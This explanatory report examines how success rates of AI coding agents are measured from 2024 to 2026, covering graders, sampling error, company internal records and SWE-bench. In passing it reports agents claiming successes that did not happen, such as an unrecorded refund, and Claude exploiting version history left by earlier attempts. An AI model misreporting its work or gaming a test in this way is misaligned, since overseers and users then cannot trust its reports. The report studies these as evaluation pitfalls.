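# How often AI agents succeed at open-ended software engineering, 2024 to 2026, and what drives the rise

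## What an open-ended coding task is, and what a success rate measures

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop: it issues commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. In 2024, programmers using AI typically asked a chatbot for a snippet and pasted it into a file. By 2026, people were giving agents whole jobs without specifying the solution. This report covers how often agents succeed at such jobs and what has driven the rise in that rate. The rise that most needs explaining is reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude, Anthropic's model, succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks of the company's engineers in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

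A success rate depends partly on which tasks are counted, what software is put around the model, how many tries are allowed and who marks the work. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### A coding agent at work

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tests agents on a small task from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django's Paginator component splits a long list into pages. The task is to let programmers loop over a Paginator directly to get its pages one after another, which takes one short addition to one file.

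The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles the prompt, a long text that contains standing instructions, the tools the model may use, the permissions in force, the folder it is working in and, at the end, the user's request. The model receives this text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to search Django's files for the word "Paginator". The model can't run the search itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

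The agent repeats that cycle for the rest of the job. It opens the file the search found, reads it, and edits it to add the missing lines. It may then run Django's tests, or write a short script that loops over a Paginator to see what happens. If an error comes back, the error text goes into the prompt and the model tries again. Real sessions follow roughly this order. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into logging, and found that agents typically read and search first, and only later edit and run build commands.

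The run ends when the model produces a plain message, such as "Paginator objects now support iteration", instead of a tool call. The edited files are the submission, and nothing in the loop checks whether the message is true.

The model gets the whole history back at every cycle, so the prompt keeps growing. The context window limits how long it can get. This is the maximum number of tokens, counting both input and output, that a model can handle in one call. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request, so it can fill the window before it finishes the task. Codex handles this by compaction, which means it replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary and continues from there.

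A long task therefore doesn't strictly need a long context window. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) insist on distinguishing task length from window length. They report as a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Any success rate therefore measures a model and a harness together, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

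### From a broken button to an empty page

Anthropic illustrates the range of engineering work with requests an engineer might get at successive stages of a career. A beginner is asked to fix a broken export button. The request specifies the part and the fault, and everybody knows the work is finished when pressing the button exports the file. A more experienced engineer is told that the network slows down under heavy load and has to find out why. This request includes a goal but no method, and nobody can describe the answer in advance. The cause might be a bad setting, a design flaw or a failing machine. The most senior people have to decide what the team should build next quarter, without being given even a goal.

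For the 76% figure, an open-ended task is one with a goal but no specified method or form for the finished answer. The slow network fits this definition. The quarterly plan is more open-ended, because the job is to choose the goal, and Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people at that. So the 76% doesn't measure how often Claude would pick the right project.

Openness is also different from difficulty. Writing a compiler that conforms to a published standard can be very hard even though the task is completely specified, while the slow network is an open-ended problem whose cause an expert may spot in five minutes. Length is different from both, and is measured by the time horizon, which ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them.

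Openness reliably makes tasks harder to mark. Somebody can write a test for the export button before the agent starts. For the slow network, they could test whether traffic speeds up afterwards, but not whether the agent found the cause or merely hid it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build such tests, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Open-ended tasks often don't meet that standard.

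### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

The cheapest way to grade an agent's code is with hidden tests, which are automated checks the agent cannot see while it works. For Paginator, a test would loop over a Paginator object and compare the pages it produces with the correct ones. Tests are fast and nearly always give the same result on the same code, but they check only the cases somebody thought of, so a patch (the set of changes an agent submits) can pass them all and still be wrong.

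Tests also reject correct work. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) took 60 Django patches that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed a stricter set, and rechecked every label against written rules. Eight of the patches were correct. One of these had failed only because the stricter test was broken. The other seven had failed because the test checked for a detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, that wasn't in the original request. Anthropic's guide describes a similar case in which the tests required a script to be at a particular location that the task didn't specify.

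A human reviewer can judge things that tests don't measure, such as whether a change fixes the cause of a problem and whether anyone would want to keep it. A rubric, a written list of criteria, makes different reviewers more consistent. Reviewing patches this way can change a score considerably. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model using a rubric rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests for a bug, for reasons such as covering only part of the problem, working around it or introducing new faults. At least five of those rejections were mistakes, because they cited compilation errors in patches that had run and passed. Human reviewers also get tired, disagree with each other and, if they only read the code, can miss faults that appear when it runs. They are also slow and expensive, which is why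 nobody has experts mark every session at a large company.

The remaining method is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work. Anthropic's 76% comes from a Claude model that reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This method doesn't need tests written beforehand, so it can grade open-ended work that tests can't.

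Shen and colleagues tested how well such judges spot bad code by giving 90 patches, 55 of them wrong by the study's corrected labels, to three Claude 5.5 models at three levels of effort each. The judges had the code and could write and run their own tests. Even the strictest setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Across all nine settings, the judges accepted a wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews but rejected a correct one in only 27 of 315. The wrong acceptances are less serious than they look, because every patch had already passed one set of tests, which made the wrong ones unusually plausible, and because for 32 of the 55 the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks.

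A judge that reads only a transcript has less evidence to work with. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service agents, whose claims can be checked against a database. An agent might announce a refund of $686 when the database has no record of one. Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on how well they told these false successes from real ones. No combination scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges gave higher scores to transcripts with confident closing language, whether or not the job was done. These were older judges and the work was not coding, so the number doesn't carry over, but the weakness is worrying for a coding agent whose run ends with that kind of message.

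*Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that presentation cues such as the order of the options, their length or a claim about who wrote them could also sway judges of code enough to change which model ranked higher.

What the judge has to decide also matters. *AgentLens* (2026) has its judges score separately whether an agent solved the problem and whether it obeyed the user's rules, since an agent can do one without the other. A poor set of categories can hide faults that the judge has noticed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a food-ordering service where the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. The scoring form had no heading for either, and 113 of the notes ended up under "brand voice".

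Finally, a judge can score only recorded sessions. A model judge gave the sessions in SWE-chat an average score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if abandoned sessions missing from the log made up 10% of all sessions, and each deserved a zero, the average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

### One attempt, the best of several, or every attempt

The same agent can have several accurate success rates, depending on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and attempts don't affect each other, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. At least one therefore succeeds 97.3% of the time. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%.

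If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Researchers call these pass@k and pass^k, and call the single-attempt rate pass@1. Pass@k is useful when there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as a reliable test. Otherwise the user has several patches and doesn't know which to keep. Pass^k is more relevant when people depend on the agent to work every time.

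In real benchmarks, an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. Suppose an agent always solves 70 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 30. Its single-attempt rate is 70%, and so are the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time, however many attempts it gets. Most agents fall between this case and one in which every task has the same chance of success. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would solve 87.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%.

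Attempts can also affect each other through the machine they run on. Anthropic's guide mentions tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts.

An agent can succeed and fail at the same task because a small difference early in a run can change the steps it takes later. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of the Paginator job with identical settings, including a temperature of zero. In theory that setting removes the randomness from a model's choice of tokens, but small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic remain. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the agent wrote in one run that it would "search" for the class and in the other that it would "check" the source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and inserted the new lines in a place that broke the program. In the second, it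 searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and got it right.

### Sampling error, and what a rise can mean

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole pool) is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For 100 tasks and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

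Comparisons between agents are even noisier. If two agents each score around 50% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be due to chance. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces this error because they tend to fail on the same ones. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points.

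All this assumes the tasks are independent. Ten bugs from one project may well be easy or hard together, and if so they carry less information than ten bugs from ten projects. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times the naive one after accounting for this grouping.

Running the agent again on the same tasks reduces the error from the agent's own variability, but not the error from which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. The agent's variability still matters. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the typical spread they observed, reliably detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

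None of this comes close to explaining a rise of 50 points. Even with only 100 sessions in each period, a rise from 26% to 76% would be about eight standard errors. The problem with large rises is whatever else changed between the two measurements.

An agent's overall success rate depends on the workload mix, the kinds of task people hand over, so it can rise even if the agent never improves. For example, if an agent succeeds at 80% of easier tasks and 30% of harder ones, its overall rate climbs from 40% to 70% when the easier tasks grow from a fifth of the work to four fifths. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in its own figures. It sorts tasks into tiers, which limits the problem but can't remove it, because the tasks within a tier may change as well.

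Graders and harnesses can matter as much. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The grader had rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the test was fixed and the model was given a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. The inference budget (the tokens, money or time an agent may spend on one attempt) can also raise the score. In the earlier calculation, enough budget for three tries and a reliable way to pick a successful one raise the success rate from 70% to 97.3%.

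A lenient judge whose error rates stay fixed makes the success rate look too high and its rise too small. For example, if a judge passes 90% of good work and 45% of bad work, and the true success rate rises from 20% to 60%, the measured rate rises from 54% to 72%. The judge could produce a rise that never happened only if its errors changed over time. That could plausibly happen, because newer models may write more convincing closing messages or fail in ways that are harder to see.

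## Success rates on the AI companies' own engineering work

Anthropic's engineers do much of their work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the 76% figure comes from transcripts of their sessions. Anthropic sorted the sessions into four tiers (trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems) and used Claude to judge which ones had succeeded.

The resulting chart has a line for each tier and covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (plotted twice, first for the period when only insiders had access) and Opus 4.7. In the text, Anthropic gives figures only for the top tier, whose success rate rose from 26% to 76%. For the other three tiers, it says only that staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often over a year. The text therefore doesn't show whether Claude improved more on open-ended problems than on routine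 ones.

In Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce the company's models. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster of machines while the crashes continued. Claude went through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days.

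The task fits the definition because neither the method nor the answer was known at the start. It was unusually easy to grade, though, because a job either crashes or doesn't. An engineer who asks why a model scores poorly on a benchmark may get a plausible explanation that nobody checks, which leaves the judge with much less evidence. It is unknown how much of the tier resembles the tasks involving crashes.

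The rule against corrections also has a weakness, because the transcript shows no correction if an engineer quietly gives up, or finds the fault a day later and fixes it in a new session. Both cases probably become more common as agents work longer without supervision. If so, part of the measured rise would come from failures that the judge can't detect from the transcript.

Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions nor a margin of error in its text. Although this hardly affects the finding of a 50-point rise, it makes comparing one model with the next harder. If each model had 100 open-ended sessions and a success rate around 75%, two models would have to differ by about 12 points for the difference to be clearly more than noise.

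### How far a change in the work could move the rate

The workload mix can change even within a single tier, because one called "open-ended problems" has room for very different jobs.

The success rate can rise without any improvement in the agent if engineers change which tasks they give it. As an invented example, suppose the tier contains two kinds of task. The agent succeeds at 85% of tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running systems, where it can test its guesses, and at 35% of tasks that involve designing new components. In November, the engineers hand over 30 diagnoses and 70 designs, and 25.5 + 24.5 = 50 of the 100 sessions succeed. By May, they have learned what the agent is good at, so they hand over 70 diagnoses and 30 designs, and 59.5 + 10.5 = 70 sessions succeed. The success rate rises by 20 points even though the agent's success rate on each kind of task is unchanged.

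With two kinds of task, a change in the mix moves the overall success rate by the change in one kind's share multiplied by the difference between the two success rates, which here is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points. The same rule gives a rough idea of how much of Anthropic's rise a change in the mix could explain. Suppose the real tier consisted of two kinds of task, one at which Claude succeeds 90% of the time and one at which it succeeds 20% of the time. If Claude had not improved, the easier kind would have had to grow from about 9% of the sessions to 80% in six months to raise the overall rate from 26% to 76%.

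There is some evidence that workloads change too slowly to explain most of a 50-point rise in success rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in that period. Operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. If the 14% of sessions that moved away from fixing code had gone to tasks with a success rate 70 points higher, the overall rate would have risen by about 10 points. Anthropic's own engineers may well change their habits faster than the average user, but they would have to change them several times faster for the mix of tasks to explain most of the rise.

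The mix of tasks can also hide an improvement, because people who come to trust an agent may give it harder work. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27% over the seven months. Price isn't the same as difficulty, and the company considers these estimates coarse. Still, the estimated value of building, operating and fixing tasks rose by about a third or more in each category, so users don't seem to have moved to easier work.

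Some of the new work at Anthropic would not have been done without Claude. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, the engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Jobs like this are on record because somebody expected Claude to manage them, and there are no earlier attempts for comparison.

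To remove the effect of the changing task mix, a company could report success separately for each kind of task and apply the November shares to both months. Suppose the agent in the invented example also improves, reaching 90% on diagnoses and 45% on designs. The published rate would rise from 50% to 76.5%, but with the November mix it would rise only to 58.5%.

### Tests in which the task stays the same

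Anthropic also has internal tests whose results don't depend on the workload. With every model release, the company gives Claude the same kind of task. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of these speedups depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the comparison between models is more informative.

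This is good evidence that the models themselves improved, because the task didn't change. However, the task is far from open-ended, since the goal is a single number that Claude can measure after every change.

In an experiment closer to open-ended work, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an unsolved problem from AI safety research, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weaker model's own performance, to 100%, the stronger model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time, perhaps ten times the hours the two people put in. The computing cost about $18,000. Anthropic notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the result didn't transfer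 cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has tested how well Claude models decide what to try next, a decision that takes up much of people's time on open-ended problems. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude had investigated a problem together, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Anthropic then gave several Claude models only the part of the session before that moment and asked each to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

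Anthropic reports that across 129 such moments, Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Each rate has a standard error of about 4 points. The 13-point gain is about twice the standard error of the difference if the two results are treated as separate samples, and probably somewhat more than that because both models faced the same moments. The improvement is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain.

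The test uses only moments at which the researcher is known to have gone wrong, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. Even at those moments, the model's proposal lost about a third of the time. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held for every decision in a session, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion more than half the time only if the researcher had gone wrong in more than two thirds of the decisions.

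The second set of moments also shows that the judge doesn't always pick a model's answer. But the judge's input includes how the session ended, which followed from the researcher's choices. When the researcher made a strong move, the judge has evidence of the good result, but no evidence of where the model's alternative would have led, because nobody tried it. The 20% may therefore be too low, for the same reason that the 64% may be too high.

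### Claude Code under a stricter definition of success

In the study of 400,000 sessions, success rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Much as in the internal method, a model first reads the whole transcript and judges whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. A second model checks the transcript for evidence of success, such as passing tests, explicit confirmation from the user, or a commit (a saved change to the code) that matches the request. Anthropic calls a session a verified success only if the first model judged it successful and the second found at least one such piece of evidence. The success rates exclude sessions without a clear goal, which were about 7.7% of the sample.

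The study also rates how much each user seems to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. The study classifies a session as troubled if it contains evidence of errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. It classifies a troubled session as abandoned if the session fails before anyone has written any code.

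| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

Even users who know their subject reach verified success in only about three sessions out of ten, although they get at least part of what they wanted in more than nine out of ten. Many sessions don't involve writing code and so can't produce a passing test, but this explains very little of the low rate of verified success. Among sessions that added or changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time.

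Some of the sessions that make up the missing 55 points only partly succeeded. Others may have succeeded completely without leaving proof, for example because the user read the new code, closed the program and committed the change later. The verified success rate is therefore roughly a lower limit on how often the agent does the job. It isn't a strict limit, because code can pass its tests and still be wrong.

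Unlike the study's rule, Anthropic's internal rule doesn't require hard evidence of success, but a session counts as a failure if the user had to correct the agent. Under the study's rule, a user of the public product could correct Claude three times, see the tests pass and still have a verified success. The internal figure of 76% therefore can't be converted into the study's terms, and the difference between it and the study's 33% doesn't mean that Claude works twice as well inside Anthropic.

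The table also suggests that success rates depend on the user. Novices did much worse even when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate users. Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs had verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, managers did slightly better than software engineers, possibly because they are more likely to tell Claude that it has given them what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

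Some of the effect of expertise may come from how expertise was measured. The model rates expertise partly by whether the user tends to correct Claude or the reverse, so a session that goes badly could make its user look less expert. Comparing similar sessions doesn't remove that problem. But if the effect is even partly real, a success rate can rise because users have got better at their part of the work. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

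Success rates rose over the seven months, both for software workers and for everyone else. These data cover a much larger group of people than Anthropic's internal record and give some support to the trend there. But Claude models again judged success by reading transcripts, and Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code.

### OpenAI's record, sorted by length

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a similar record of the company's own research organisation, which includes the people who build research infrastructure. It groups tasks by how long a person would need for them, not by how open-ended they are. An AI agent acting as judge looked for the true outcome of each task. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several task lengths.

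The charts leave out tasks whose outcome the judge found uncertain, which could make the success rates too high. For example, if 60 tasks out of 100 have a clear outcome and 36 of those succeed, the reported rate is 60%. If only 10 of the other 40 succeeded, the real rate is 46%. OpenAI's chart of success over time includes only points with at least 50 sessions and 50 users.

According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If agents had finished 60% of these tasks in total, for example, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help.

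OpenAI's 18 November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents completed tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even if each rate came from only 50 sessions, both rises would be more than two standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap between OpenAI's 35% and Anthropic's 76% may partly reflect differences in task length and judging. Anthropic's crashing jobs would have taken a person two to three days, but an open-ended problem can be short, and many in Anthropic's top tier may take a skilled engineer less than an hour. OpenAI also tried to establish what had happened in each task, while Anthropic asks its judge whether the session clearly went well. A more lenient judge at Anthropic could alone produce much of the gap.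 The rates can't be used to compare the two companies' agents until the same judge marks both sets of sessions.

OpenAI's success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives rates from the same update of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* gives rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research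 infrastructure.

These differences make the workload mix a more serious problem for OpenAI's figures than for Anthropic's. In January, researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, but OpenAI singled out the increases in technical help and run monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. If, hypothetically, these two grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks of a given length, and agents succeeded at 75% of them and 30% of everything else, the overall rate would rise from about 35% to 48% with no improvement in the agents. That increase would equal more than half of the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks.

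The real effect could be much smaller. OpenAI measured the growth of each category in tokens, not tasks, and monitoring may be more common among short tasks than long ones. According to the Russian article's account of the November update, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October.

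In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam interpreted the September charts much less favorably. He noted that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He put their 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July, and found that July's results were similar to the average for that period. He also pointed out that Anthropic's own September ratings of its AI research work included no tasks that AI had completed fully autonomously.

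His reading is compatible with OpenAI's claim that success rates rose. Researchers used agents much more in the summer than in January, so if the average counts every session equally, it mostly reflects the later months and would be close to July's rate. A short 80% horizon is also compatible with fast progress on long tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 80%, which at OpenAI is about 15 minutes. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks can double from 23% to 46% and still be far below 80%.

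Failures on short tasks hold the horizon down, and some of them happen because the request is ambiguous or impossible, or because the agent's tools break. Naam adjusted for this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published after the November update, and got an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, longer than the company's unadjusted figure. The adjustment is reasonable for measuring the model, but the unadjusted figure is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how often an ambiguous request will end well, since ambiguity is part of most open-ended work. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so the 15 minutes from September and the 16 minutes from November don't show that progress stopped. Naam describes the horizon as growing between June and October, but far more slowly than forecasters had expected.

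Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it, but the chart covers a single period and so can't show a trend. He also complains that Anthropic has released no internal data as detailed as OpenAI's.

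## Benchmarks of well-specified repairs: SWE-bench and its successors

Public benchmarks avoid two weaknesses of the companies' own records. Every model attempts the same tasks, so the workload mix can't change, and hidden tests, not a model judge, grade the work. But someone has to know what a correct answer looks like before the agent starts. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, meets this requirement by using bugs that people have already fixed.

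### How a bug report becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They selected pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

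OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function named kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x − 1). The agent gets this report and a copy of SymPy from just before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. After the agent submits a patch, the grader runs the tests, and the agent succeeds only if all of them pass. Some of the tests failed on the old code. In this example, they call kernS on the same expression and check the result. The other tests passed on the old code and are included to catch a patch that repairs kernS but breaks something else.

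The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the official fix changes about 33, so finding the lines to change is a large part of the task.

### From 2% to 81%

In October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the full set. It had to write each patch in one go rather than work as an agent, using files that a search program had picked out because they seemed relevant. At one of the prompt sizes Jimenez and colleagues tried, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. But Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when they gave it the right files, so the search wasn't the main problem.

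By August 2024, the best agents were solving 20% of the full set. OpenAI had noticed that some of the remaining tasks looked impossible, and it asked 93 developers to check 1,699 of them. Three developers looked at each task, and OpenAI removed it if any one of them reported a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. In one of those, the hidden test required a warning with an exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

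GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified but 16% of the full set. Claude 2's 1.96% was on the full set, so comparing it with GPT-4o's score on Verified makes progress look about twice as large as it was. OpenAI found that scores were also higher on Verified among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if it had removed impossible tasks and not simply kept easier ones. The tasks are small, though. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

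In February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slowdown could mean that the remaining tasks were too hard for the agents or that the tasks were flawed.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, rejected any patch without a function called get_annotation, a name the request never mentions. In another 18.8%, the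 tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the request. One SymPy task came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the request described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, 27.6% of the set, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. About 82 of these were flawed, or 16% of all 500 tasks. The other 362 tasks can't have impossible tests, because o3 passed them consistently. Some may have tests that are too lenient, but an audit of problems a model failed wouldn't find those.

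If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, is close to that limit, which is why people call Verified saturated, meaning that scores are too near the practical maximum to distinguish between models.

Some agents solved tasks that should have been nearly impossible, which led OpenAI to suspect contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the hidden tests required an edit_only parameter that wasn't in the request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1.

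OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2's chat version reproduced a fix from a fragment of the request, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a task's details and its fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the solutions, but OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

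These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks. We can't tell from them how many points this added, because a model that remembers a fix might have found it anyway. The fix GPT-5.2 recalled adds two lines that stop Django from querying its database when the username is missing, and the title of the bug report already describes almost exactly that change. Memory matters more when the tests check for something that nobody could infer from the request. The 31 nearly impossible tasks amount to 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose in its last six months. Models may have solved some of them by lucky guesses, but the last few points on Verified can't be trusted as a measure of skill.

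### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent contamination by taking 731 public tasks and 858 held-out ones from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and another 276 from private code that Scale obtained from startups. They also left out trivial edits, and the average official fix changes 107 lines in four files.

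The designers made sure that the larger tasks were no more open-ended. People rewrote each request, added a list of requirements based on the official fix and the hidden tests and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. The requirements describe what the code should do, but not how to write it. Deng and colleagues call this a setting without any ambiguity, and acknowledge that real engineering tasks are often less clear.

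According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of the leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise comes from differences in how the tests were run. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives 23.3% as GPT-5's score, but Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 at high effort. Starting from that score would cut the rise from 57 points to 38.5. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness. On Scale's leaderboard, which uses a more standardised set-up, the best score in June 2026 was 59.1%, from the older GPT-5.4.

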